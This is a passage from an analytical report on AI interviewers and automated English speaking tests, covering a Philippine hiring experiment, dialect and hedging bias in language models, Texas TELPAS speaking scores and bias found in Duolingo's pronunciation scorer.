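The people hired after AI interviews did not leave sooner, as they should have if recruiters had simply become more lenient. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of the AI group were still employed a month after starting, compared with 56.5% of the human group. This difference is only weakly significant once the analysis accounts for similar outcomes among applicants with the same recruiter. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

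The most likely explanation is that the AI collected more useful information. It covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, who ended many more interviews early. However, recruiters judged the human-led interviews they had conducted themselves, but reviewed the AI-led ones afterwards from recordings. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could also do by using two people.

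PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended.

### Accent, language scores and applicants' preferences

Jabarian and Henkel do not break down their main results by accent. All the jobs were in the Philippines, where the typical accent, they note, is close to an American one. The applicants therefore probably varied less in accent than applicants in London or New York would. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that results from one company, labour market and type of job may not apply elsewhere.

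A higher average offer rate can hide harm to a small group of applicants. The voice agent had technical failures in 7% of interviews, and another 5% of applicants refused to continue with it. If it had also misunderstood 2% of applicants so badly that none of them received an offer, its offer rate would have fallen from 9.73% to about 9.5%, still above the 8.70% for applicants interviewed by humans.

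The results on language scores are more informative. Recruiters gave more weight to the written English test after AI interviews and less to their own rating of the interview:

| One standard deviation higher on | Increase in chance of an offer, human interviewer | Increase in chance of an offer, AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Written English test | 10.8 points | 13.6 points |
| Recruiter's rating of the interview | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |

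An accent cannot lower a score for reading and writing, so this change could help an applicant who writes well but whom recruiters mark down for their speech. It would hurt someone who speaks English better than they write it.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Their English test scores averaged 3.14 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. They may have expected the AI to be more patient or less judgemental, but convenience is another likely reason, because the AI could call at any time. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, also lists perceived fairness and a more standardised interview among the possible reasons.

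In a survey after the interviews, 3.3% of respondents in the AI group said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed it, and 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. The question did not cover accent or language, though one applicant asked PSG in the comment box not to discriminate over "how I speak in English".

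Applicants are much less keen on some other automated interviews. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Only 40% of those invited to a one-way interview completed it, compared with 68% for a live video interview with a person. Whether software or people would judge the recording made no significant difference, so the main deterrent seems to have been the one-way format. In the *Better Together* (2025) experiment, about a quarter of applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it.

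Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also hurt some of them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the Philippine experiment, in which employers treat that choice as information about the applicant. In the model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. The same reasoning raises a concern about disability, because an applicant who stutters might choose a human interviewer only because software cuts them off, and an employer should not treat that choice as evidence of their ability.

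### The case for automation

The best argument for AI interviewers is that human ones are inconsistent and often prejudiced. PSG's 131 recruiters differed widely in how often they made offers, so an applicant's chances depended on which recruiter they got. An AI agent can ask everyone the same questions and does not get tired or bored.

In the American experiment, four professional recruiters each scored about 250 interviews in random order and showed signs of fatigue. Their average scores changed over the day, and the scores they gave later in the day were worse at predicting who would find a new job. They also tended to give all five of an applicant's answers similar scores, which suggests that the first answer influenced how they judged the rest.

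There is also good evidence that people penalise accents and dialects. The meta-analysis that Freie Universität Berlin summarised found that a dialect or accent can disadvantage job applicants. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which listeners rated people with nonstandard accents as less competent and less hireable.

Similar penalties occur outside hiring. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a Black speaker gave an alibi. Listeners considered the speaker less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in standard American English. The paper also cites evidence that speakers of the dialect earn less than their peers who use standard English.

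Software that judges only transcripts might avoid some of this prejudice. Avery and colleagues had a commercial system and the recruiters score the same 1,019 one-way interviews. Like HireVue's models, the system built on RoBERTa and used no sound or video. The results were more favourable to minority applicants, most of them Black or Hispanic:

| Measure | Recruiters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants' average score, in standard deviations from the overall average | −0.09 | +0.12 |
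| Minority share of the top 10% | 30% | 42% |
| Increase in chance of a new job within a year, per standard deviation of score | 4 points | 7 points |

The software's scores therefore also better predicted who found work, although finding a new job is only a rough sign of ability and may itself reflect discrimination.

Accent may explain part of the gap between the recruiters and the software, but the experiment cannot show how much. The recruiters heard every applicant and saw those who recorded video, so they could have reacted to accent, dialect or appearance. Giving them only transcripts would have helped separate these causes. The software's training may also have led it to favour minority applicants, since some vendors, including HireVue, penalise score differences between racial groups when they build their models. The comparison left out 25 applicants whose answers were too short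 for the software to score, possibly including people whose speech it failed to transcribe.

Automation helps nonstandard speakers only if the model scores their speech fairly. Its consistency is a drawback when a popular model is flawed, because the flaw affects applicants at every company that uses the model, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants that recruiter sees.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

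Employers that use AI interviewers have a practical reason to automate judging too, since a language model could review an interview in seconds. Among people PSG hired through online applications, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after AI interviews and 2.6 days after human ones, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

To test whether such a model is prejudiced against a dialect, researchers can use the matched-guise method, which linguists developed to study prejudice in people. Listeners rate recordings with the same content in two dialects or accents, so any difference in the ratings comes from how the speaker talks.

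Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and put them into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be". They then compared how probable the model considered a word in each case:

P(word | dialect version) and P(word | standard version).

One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". If the model assigns "intelligent" a lower probability after the dialect version, it associates the dialect with lower intelligence, even though the prompt never mentions race. The team also compared unpaired tweets in the two varieties and found similar results.

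All 12 models tested, including versions of RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to match dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. They associated standard English most with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the top five adjectives from each model were all positive. When the prompt contained dialect instead, the top five were all negative, such as "lazy" and "ignorant". Training with human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about race more positive without significantly reducing the dialect prejudice. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against it.

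These results are mainly of historical interest, because the newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. They still matter for RoBERTa, which interview vendors continue to build on, although further training on interviews may change its behaviour. The models also judged people from a single tweet. An interview answer gives a scoring model much more relevant evidence, which would probably reduce the effect of dialect.

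*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly. If this also happens with interviews, asking a model to pick the better of two candidates is riskier than having it score each one separately.

Perfect transcription would not remove dialect prejudice and might increase it. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of African American English, including the missing "is" or "are", and every one triggered negative stereotypes. A recogniser that changes "she happy" to "she's happy" hides the dialect feature from the scoring model, while a perfect transcript preserves it. An employer that switches to a more accurate recogniser should therefore retest the scores as well as the transcripts.

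### Hedging

Language models can also penalise a cautious way of speaking. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 interview questions, but added hedges such as "I think" and "it seems" to one of them. Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

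Every model preferred the confident answers. The average score was 3.28 for confident answers and 2.61 for hedged ones, a drop of 20%. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is close to the gap divided by the lower score.) Models also rejected candidates with hedged answers more often. Instructions and other methods meant to reduce the bias worked well for some models and poorly for others.

Kharchenko and colleagues present this mainly as a risk to women, who hedge more often in interviews. But the difference they cite is small: women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, or about one extra hedge in a 500-word answer. The benchmark compared answers with hedges to answers without any, so it gives little evidence about the effect of such a small difference. The penalty could be far larger for people who hedge habitually. They might include some people who stutter and use phrases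 like "I think" to gain time before a difficult word, though the benchmark did not test this.

Penalising hedges is also less clearly wrong. "I think the server failed" may express real uncertainty, which matters if the job requires a diagnosis. An employer needs to decide whether the interview should measure confidence before it can call the penalty a bias.

### Models that take in the voice

Spoken-dialogue models process the recording itself, so an applicant's accent, pitch and pauses can directly affect their judgement. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models on short statements by job applicants. Speech synthesisers read the same statements in voices that differed in age, gender or accent (American, British, Indian, Australian or African), and each model decided whether the applicant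 was suitable.

For each statement, the team measured how far the chance of a positive decision for one group differed from that for each other group, ignoring which group did better, and averaged the differences. The table gives the highest average for any group, in percentage points:

| Model | Accent | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.2 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 15.8 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
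| Gemini 2.5 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.0 | 16.9 | 18.2 |

Accent mattered less than age or gender for every model, but it still affected decisions when the words were identical. Because the measure ignores direction, it does not show which accents did worse. A model that favoured an American voice on one statement and an Indian voice on the next would score high on this measure even if it accepted both equally often overall. Such a model would be arbitrary but would not systematically disadvantage either group. Synthetic accents may also be milder than real ones.

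In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models recordings of 406 people who spoke English as a second language, all reading the same paragraph. They asked the models to act as a senior HR manager and assess each speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and suitable pay. The difference in assessments between accents averaged 2.3 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the maximum difference). The average was 12.3 when the same models suggested hobbies for the speakers.

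The low figure for hiring does not rule out bias against foreign accents, because the test compared those accents only with each other. A model that marked them all down equally, relative to native speakers, would have scored 0. The speakers also read a standard text instead of answering an interview question. Four models scored exactly 0, perhaps because the text gave them so little to assess that they wrote much the same review for everyone. In a second test, 24 speakers each read 400 sentences, and seven of the 12 models showed small but statistically significant differences by accent in the hiring task.

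Voice can affect an AI interviewer's replies as well as its scores. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues gave three models the same 40 questions in six accents, with male and female voices. How closely the replies addressed the question varied with the combination of accent and gender, especially for one model. Some replies asked the speaker to repeat the question in English, although it was already in English. An interviewer that did this would use up the applicant's time and might unsettle them before they had given a proper answer.

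These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, and included no deaf speakers or people who stutter. Those speakers may be most at risk from models that take in audio, because a deaf accent or a long stuttering block can affect such a model's judgment even when it recognizes every word.

Scoring the audio could still help some of the same people by avoiding transcription errors. To find out which effect is larger, a vendor could have the same model score an automatic transcript and a human transcript, as in the test suggested for D.K.'s interview, and also the recording. If a group's scores trailed other groups' by more with the recording than with the human transcript, the voice itself would be the likely cause.

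## The Texas speaking test for English learners

Each spring, about a million pupils in Texas take the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS), which tests listening, speaking, reading and writing. These pupils speak another language at home and failed an English assessment when they entered school. Since 2018, those in grade 2 and above have answered the speaking questions into a microphone, and software has scored most of their answers.

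Scores fell sharply with the change, according to The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English*. In the four years before it, when teachers rated speaking, about half of pupils in grades 4–12 reached the top level. Since 2018, about 10% have done so each year.

Pupils score Beginning, Intermediate, Advanced or Advanced High in each part. Before 2024, they had to take the test every year until they reached Advanced High in all four parts. Now they can stop once they reach Advanced High in three parts and at least Advanced in the fourth. A pupil who scores Intermediate in speaking must still take the test again, even with Advanced High in the other three parts.

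Students don't need to pass TELPAS to graduate, but many districts place English learners in extra English classes, which can conflict with electives and advanced courses. Teachers may also hesitate to recommend these students for advanced courses, which matter for college admission. TELPAS results count for 3% of the state's ratings of schools and districts.

### How the state scores an answer

Before 2018, trained teachers assessed pupils' English by talking to them one to one or observing them during the year. Pupils now have 45 seconds to answer a simple question and 90 seconds for a complex one, and they can record a second attempt. The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* (2024) gives these times as limits, though the Tribune describes them as required lengths. Depending on grade, the median answer from pupils at the top level lasted 18 to 32 seconds on the simple questions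 and 53 to 59 seconds on the complex ones. The median for Beginning pupils was zero seconds. Some of these pupils might have talked to a teacher they knew, but a silent recording gets the lowest score whether a person or a machine rates it.

The Texas Education Agency's *TELPAS Speaking Scoring Guide Grades 9–12* (2025) sets out the rubric for questions worth up to four points. The table compares typical answers at two and four points:

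| Aspect | Two points | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Simple, original ideas | Addresses the whole task |
| Grammar | Mostly simple sentences; errors limit communication | Complex sentences; errors rarely interfere |
| Vocabulary | Mostly basic words | Close to that of native English-speaking peers |
| Pronunciation and fluency | Pauses to search for words; some errors limit understanding | Few brief pauses; errors rarely interfere with understanding |
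| Use of first language | Some words in another language | Not mentioned |

Edith Treviño, a former English specialist at one of the state's education service centres, now helps pupils prepare for the test. She told the Tribune she worries that the software may penalise fluent pupils who have an accent, mix in a few words of their first language or don't use academic language.

Under the rubric, an accent alone should not lower a score. One sample answer earned four points although the pupil's pronunciation showed that English was not their first language, and another did so despite an informal style that included "and stuff like that". If software marks down answers like these, it departs from the rubric. But the guide lists the Spanish word "que" among the faults of a two-point answer, so a human scorer might also penalise mixed languages.

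The rubric treats frequent long pauses as a possible sign that a pupil is struggling to communicate, so a child who stutters could be misjudged. Some pupils qualify for a teacher's rating instead of the online speaking test, and in rare cases a school committee can excuse a pupil from the speaking part because of a disability.

The Texas Education Agency's most detailed account of how it trains the scoring software is for writing. The software learns from human scores on answers to each question. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* puts the sample at about 3,000 human-scored answers per question for STAAR, the state's general school tests. For speaking, the agency's *Technical Digest 2020–2021* says that staff check, on trial questions, how well human scorers agree with each other and with the software.

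In 2024, at least 25% of the TELPAS speaking and writing tests went to human scorers, compared with 17 to 23% in the previous six years. The software sends them answers that its training has not prepared it to handle. Humans also score a random sample as a check, and in 2024 that sample was 15% of speaking answers.

### What caused the fall

The agency says results often change when a state starts to evaluate pupils "in a standardized manner". It also told the Tribune that speaking and writing are harder than listening and reading, that humans train and monitor the software, and that a technical advisory council approved it. Jennifer Phillips, who has taught bilingual pupils for two decades, says the test's "artificial environment" makes pupils' speech less natural.

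The fall in scores cannot settle this disagreement, because Texas changed the format, the scorer, the rubric and the marks needed for each level at once. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS) Grades 2–12 Standard-Setting Technical Report* (2018), panels recommended the new marks that summer using results from the new test, and they saw what share of pupils their proposals would put at each level.

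The earlier ratings are also an uncertain baseline. The state last audited teachers' speaking ratings in 2011, so nobody had recently checked them when teachers were placing about half of pupils at the top level. Teachers may have been generous to pupils they knew, or they may have heard better English in class than a microphone test can capture.

Harsh scoring by the software is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If scores follow a normal distribution and 10% of pupils reach the top level, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. For half of pupils to reach it, human scorers would have to score the same recordings 1.28 standard deviations higher on average. The agency would probably notice a gap that large in its random samples.

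Even if the gap were much smaller, with human scores 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 16% of pupils would reach the top level instead of 10%, which is roughly 60,000 more pupils a year.

A later change to the writing test helps to separate the effect of software from that of standardisation. Teachers used to rate collections of classroom writing, but in 2023 the state replaced these ratings with an online test. In 2024, humans scored every written answer in grades 2 and 3, while software scored most answers from grade 4 upwards. The table compares average levels from the agency's two digests, counting Beginning as 1 and Advanced High as 4:

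| Grade | Writing, 2021 (teachers) | Writing, 2024 (online test) | Change in writing | Change in reading | Scorer of writing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.79 | −0.34 | −0.17 | Humans |
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.93 | −0.53 | −0.19 | Humans |
| 4 | 2.74 | 2.17 | −0.57 | +0.02 | Mostly software |

Writing results fell almost as much in grade 3, where software scored none of the writing, as in grade 4. Some of the fall in grades 2 and 3 may reflect weaker pupils, since reading results in those grades also fell, though by much less. A standardised test with new cut-offs can therefore lower results considerably without automated scoring, which supports the agency's explanation. The comparison can't show how much the software contributed to the fall in speaking results, because in speaking tests it also has to process accents and poor recordings.

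### Rescoring as evidence

Districts can request that human scorers review a speaking test. Scores rose in 13% of the tests reviewed in 2022 and 9% of those reviewed in 2023. Software had originally scored more than 95% of the tests whose scores rose. Critics take these figures as evidence that the software is inaccurate.

The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the reviewed tests software had first scored. In 2022, scores rose on 130 of every 1,000 tests reviewed. If software had first scored 800 of those 1,000, at least 124 of its scores rose (15.5%), compared with at most 6 of the 200 human scores (3%). That would strongly suggest that software was more likely than humans to score pupils too low. But if software had first scored 95% of the reviewed tests, the two rates would be about the same.

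Districts also choose which tests to challenge. A review is free if the score rises and costs the school $50 if it doesn't, so districts have a reason to send only the tests they expect to rise. At a success rate of 13%, each higher score costs an average of

$50 × 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ $335.

At 9%, the cost is about $506. These costs help explain why reviews cover less than 1% of TELPAS tests each year. Errors in the other tests go uncorrected, and nobody knows how common they are.

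The Spring Branch district's requests for review succeeded much more often. It sent more than 800 speaking tests for review in 2022, and over a third received a higher score. In 2023, about half did, while the statewide success rate fell. The district may have become better at choosing which tests to send, or its pupils may speak in ways that the software scores inaccurately. In either case, its results can't be applied to all pupils in Texas.

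Some scores would rise on review even if the first scorer had no bias, because trained people also disagree. In the 2024 writing test, two human scorers gave different marks to 12 to 25% of longer answers in grades 2 and 3. If the second mark was higher half the time, 6 to 12% of answers would gain from a second reading. These figures are not directly comparable with the 9 and 13%, because a speaking score combines many answers, but they show why a review rate needs a human baseline. The reported figures cover only increases, so it would also help to know how many scores would have fallen on review.

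### Agreement between software and human scorers

The agency's random samples avoid the problem of districts choosing the tests. It publishes the correlation between pupils' total speaking scores from humans and from software:

| Grades | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 4–5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 9–12 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The 2021 figures come from about 5,000 pupils in each grade band, and the 2024 samples were six to nine times as large. Agreement is higher than the average of 0.69 that HireVue reports for its interview scores, although the tasks differ.

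These correlations show that software and humans rank pupils similarly, but they would not reveal whether the software scores every pupil lower than humans do by the same amount. Comparing average human and machine scores would reveal this, but the Texas Education Agency's digests don't give those averages for speaking, or the rate of exact agreement. For longer written answers in grades 4–12, the agency reports that software and humans gave the same mark 75 to 84% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point.

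The digests also don't break down the speaking correlations by pupils' first language or disability, so poor agreement for a small group could go unnoticed. Publishers of some commercial English exams do test for bias by first language.

### A study to separate the causes

Texas may already have most of the data needed to measure the software's effect. The 2024 random samples contain 146,441 entries, apparently one per pupil, each with a human and a machine score. The agency could publish the average human and machine scores, and the share of pupils that each kind of scoring would put at each level, for all pupils and by group. A second person should score some of the recordings without seeing the other scores, to show how much human scorers differ.

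The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) is a partial model for evaluating the speaking test. It tested scoring software on written answers, using a full random sample and, separately, answers where the software had low confidence. The software performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, which supports sending them to human scorers.

Measuring the effect of the format would require new recordings. A random sample of pupils could take the microphone test and also talk to a trained examiner, with half doing the conversation first. The same human scorers would then apply the same rubric to both recordings, and each pupil's teacher would provide a rating by the pre-2018 method. Every pupil would have four results on the same four-level scale:

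- T, the teacher's rating;
- C, the human score for the conversation;
- M, the human score for the microphone test;
- S, the software's score for the microphone test.

The total difference between the old and new methods then splits into three parts:

T − S = (T − C) + (C − M) + (M − S)

T − C is the effect of replacing the teacher's judgement with a single scored conversation, C − M is the effect of the microphone format, and M − S is the effect of the software. If M − S were large only for pupils with strong accents, the state would need to fix or replace the software for them. If C − M were large, better software would not help much, because pupils would be saying less or speaking less well into the microphone than in conversation.

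Human scorers may mark down accents too, so a small M − S would not prove that the scores are fair. The study would also measure effects on today's pupils, who may differ from those of 2018.

### Access to recordings and the next test

Until recently, districts usually had to decide which scores to challenge without hearing the answers. Some educators told the Tribune that a state official had said only parents could request recordings. The Texas Education Agency said the official had misspoken and promised districts and parents easier access to all responses from the 2024–25 school year. The agency's *How to View Released TELPAS Items* explains that districts can see pupils' responses alongside the questions once the state releases a test to the public. Better access should help districts choose which tests to challenge, so a larger share of reviewed scores could rise even if the software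 doesn't change.

Texas has also started to rescore some written answers without schools having to request it. House Bill 8 requires human rescoring on certain reading and language arts tests from 2027–28. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the agency began early, in December 2025, with essays by pupils who were one point short of the next level. The announcement doesn't mention TELPAS. A similar rule for speaking would help pupils whose schools can't afford to challenge scores. But it wouldn't measure the software's accuracy well, because it would check only pupils just below a cut-off and miss those the software had placed too high.

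Texas plans to introduce a new TELPAS with five levels instead of four in the 2028–29 school year. The Texas Education Agency says in its notice to districts for 2026–27 that the current levels will stay in use for two transition years. The tests in those years will include only questions that fit both the old and the new English standards, according to the agency's *TELPAS Resources*.

The notice doesn't specify whether software will score speaking on the new test. If the state changes the scorer or the format along with the levels, it will again be unable to tell which change affected the results. To avoid this, it could give a random sample of pupils both tests in the changeover year and have human scorers, as well as any software, score both sets of recordings.

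## The Duolingo English Test and other automated oral exams

An exam in spoken English may have a reason to score accents, unlike an interview about problem solving. Universities and immigration authorities ask people from abroad to prove that they can communicate in English, which depends partly on pronunciation. Software now scores speech in several of the exams these institutions accept, including the Duolingo English Test, TOEFL and Pearson's PTE Academic. Whether the software treats accents fairly depends on the exam's definition of good pronunciation.

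### When accent belongs in the construct

Accentedness is how noticeably someone's speech differs from a native speaker's. *Assessing intelligibility as conceptualised within the CEFR-companion volume (CV) framework* (Wang and Zheng, 2025) defines intelligibility as what listeners understand of the speech, and comprehensibility as how difficult they find it to understand. Researchers can measure intelligibility by asking listeners to write down what they hear, and comprehensibility by asking them to rate how much effort it took to understand.

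A strong accent can be fully intelligible. Saying "f" for "th" makes an accent obvious, but few pairs of English words depend on that contrast. Many more depend on the contrast between "l" and "n", such as "light" and "night", so a speaker who says "n" for "l" can end up saying a different word. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which listeners found speakers harder to understand when they mixed up consonants that separate many words.

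A university needs to know whether lecturers and students will understand an applicant, and a visa office has a similar interest in how well an applicant will manage with employers, doctors and officials. Both have reason to measure intelligibility, but neither has a good reason to measure accentedness. Comprehensibility also matters, especially for a graduate student who will teach, but it depends partly on the listener's familiarity with the accent and willingness to make an effort.

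### Duolingo's pronunciation scorer

Duolingo, best known for its language-learning app, runs an English exam that people take at home in about an hour. According to the exam's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), more than 5,900 academic programmes accept it, and the company certified 467,174 tests in the year to June 2025. Test takers describe a photograph, answer longer questions and hold a simulated conversation. Software scores their speech on content, coherence, vocabulary, grammar, fluency and pronunciation.

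The manual gives the speech recogniser's confidence in its own transcript as an example of a pronunciation measure. Duolingo treats this as a sign of intelligibility, although people may easily understand speech that software transcribes poorly. Cai and colleagues, all six of whom worked at Duolingo, tried to build a better measure.

Their scorer uses Whisper to transcribe the answer, then converts the transcript into the speech sounds the recording should contain. It divides the recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds, groups the slices by sound, and compares each sound with a reference learned from many speakers. The model combines these comparisons into measures for words and then for longer stretches of speech, so it can also account for stress and rhythm. The final score is an average across the answer.

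The training data were 2,624 recordings, each about half a minute long, from 1,312 test takers. Most of the test takers spoke one of 29 first languages other than English, and the rest were native English speakers. Expert raters gave each recording a single mark from 1 to 6, matching the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a widely used scale of language ability. The marking guide covered individual sounds, stress and intonation, and how easily a listener could understand the speaker.

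The table shows how closely each method followed the human ratings, as a rank correlation:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| A second human rater | 0.86 |
| Duolingo's new scorer | 0.82 |
| Microsoft's tool, prosody score (stress, rhythm and intonation) | 0.77 |
| Microsoft's tool, pronunciation score | 0.75 |
| Whisper's recognition confidence | 0.72 |
| The new scorer's design, trained on Mandarin speakers reading aloud | 0.71 |
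| Probability of each expected sound | 0.66 |

The comparison favours Duolingo because its scorer, unlike Microsoft's tool, was trained on other recordings marked by the same raters whose marks it had to predict. When Cai and colleagues trained a scorer of the same design on a public dataset of Mandarin speakers, the correlation fell to 0.71, below Microsoft's. Duolingo's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the training data, and another university's raters might agree less closely with its scorer.

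### Lower scores on Windows computers

Cai and colleagues then checked whether the scorer gave different results to people with the same human rating. They used the equation

F = b₀ + b₁G + b₂θ + ε,

where F is the machine score, θ the human rating, G is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and ε is what remains unexplained. If b₁ is negative, the group gets lower machine scores than other people with the same rating. They ran this test for gender, type of computer and each family of first languages.

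They found almost no bias by gender. But every method they tested gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human rating, and the gap was largest for Duolingo's new scorer.

The training data probably explain why. They contained about 2.5 times as many recordings from Windows users as from Mac users, and raters had marked the Windows users 0.48 standard deviations lower on average. Mac users may really have spoken better English, since families who can afford an expensive laptop can also afford lessons. Cai and colleagues think the model learned to associate poorer sound quality with poorer pronunciation. A Windows user with excellent pronunciation would then lose marks because of how other Windows users speak.

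Background noise can explain only part of the difference in sound between Mac and Windows recordings. Mac recordings averaged a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 decibels and Windows recordings 29, but the ratio varied by about 7 decibels within each group. Microphones and rooms may matter more.

Some of the gap could also be a statistical artefact. Human ratings contain chance errors, and because Windows users had lower marks on average, a Windows user with a mark of 4 is slightly more likely than a Mac user with the same mark to have had a generous rater. Even an unbiased scorer would then place the Windows user a little lower. With a correlation of 0.86 between raters, the effect would be at most about

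(1 − 0.86) × 0.48 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This would affect all the scorers to a similar degree, so it explains little of the extra gap in Duolingo's.

The new scorer also gave lower marks than expected to speakers from two of the 14 language families. Cai and colleagues discuss Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi, and again suggest that the model learned from lower average ratings in the training data. The evidence here is weaker than for Windows. With 16 comparisons and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone could flag about one group.

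### Remedies

In the article, Cai and colleagues write that Duolingo would have to address these problems before using the scorer in the exam. In a blog post about the article, Duolingo says it has since balanced the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulated different recording conditions, added more accented speech and monitored bias during training. Its exam now uses an extended and updated version of the scorer.

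The post doesn't give the Windows or language gaps after these changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked. Having equal numbers of Windows and Mac recordings in the training data might not be enough. If the Windows recordings still had lower ratings, the model could still learn to link the sound of a Windows computer with a low mark, so Duolingo would also need to balance the ratings within each type of computer. The scores for the extra accented speech were "estimated", and if an earlier scorer supplied the estimates, they could carry over its bias.

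Duolingo could test this directly, at little expense, by recording the same people on a Windows computer and a Mac at the same time and comparing the two scores. Since the speech would be identical, any consistent difference would come from the equipment.

The article deserves credit for reporting these faults, since a vendor has little commercial reason to publish them. But as far as Duolingo's account shows, no outside group has repeated the analysis on the current version.

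### Comparing people of equal ability

Cai and colleagues looked for measurement bias, which testing specialists also call differential functioning. To detect it, they had to compare people of equal ability.

*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 15,000 pupils learning English who took the American school speaking test mentioned earlier. In grades 2 and 3, Mandarin speakers were about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of Spanish speakers in listening, reading and writing. Without adjusting for this difference, a test that scored both groups fairly would look heavily biased against Spanish speakers.

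The team therefore sorted pupils into ten bands by their results in those three skills and compared speaking scores within each band. Leaving speaking out of the matching was important, because a biased speaking score would otherwise have helped to define which pupils counted as equal. For each language group, the measure was

z = (group's average − average of Spanish speakers with the same spread of ability) / standard deviation.

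In grades 9 to 12, human scores for other groups differed from those of equally able Spanish speakers by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, ignoring direction, which testing organisations classify as moderate. Most of these groups scored higher than the Spanish speakers. Using BERT to score automatic transcripts increased the average difference by only 0.025.

Transcription accuracy varied much more than this. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 26% for Vietnamese speakers in these grades and 9% for Arabic speakers, yet BERT's scores for the Vietnamese pupils stayed close to those given by humans. The study used 2022 transcripts and a 2018 language model, so its results are weak evidence about current products, but the method is still sound.

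Matching on other skills has a weakness of its own. It assumes that people who read and write equally well should also speak equally well, and schooling can make that false. Scores from the Duolingo exam show the difficulty. The table gives averages by first language for the year to June 2025, on a scale from 10 to 160, as reported by Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, the exam's demographic report:

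| First language | Speaking | Writing | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 136 | 129 | 120 | 124 |
| Spanish | 117 | 115 | 110 | 111 |
| Punjabi | 114 | 104 | 107 | 104 |
| Mandarin | 99 | 107 | 105 | 104 |
| Vietnamese | 90 | 107 | 98 | 94 |
| Japanese | 83 | 92 | 93 | 90 |

On average, Swedish speakers outscore Japanese speakers by 52 points in speaking, but also by 26 points in reading, where accent cannot affect the score. At least part of the speaking gap must therefore be a real difference between the test takers. Vietnamese speakers average 17 points less in speaking than in writing, which could mean that the software scores Vietnamese accents too harshly or that schools in Vietnam teach writing better than conversation.

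Punjabi speakers show the opposite pattern, with speaking as their best skill. High average scores can coexist with bias, however, and the experimental scorer's marks were a concern for speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, which include Punjabi.

Michalowski and colleagues do not try to separate real differences from bias. They also warn that people who choose to take the exam are not representative of everyone who speaks their language.

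Comparisons of how closely software agrees with human raters also need care. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model's agreement with raters was low for essays by Chinese speakers. More of those essays were at a low level, which may have caused the low agreement.

Uehara's test of a fluency score was also limited by small groups, of between 4 and 20 people. The score's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 depending on the speakers' background, but the 95% confidence interval for the group at 0.40 ran from −0.16 to 0.85.

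### Bias that raters share

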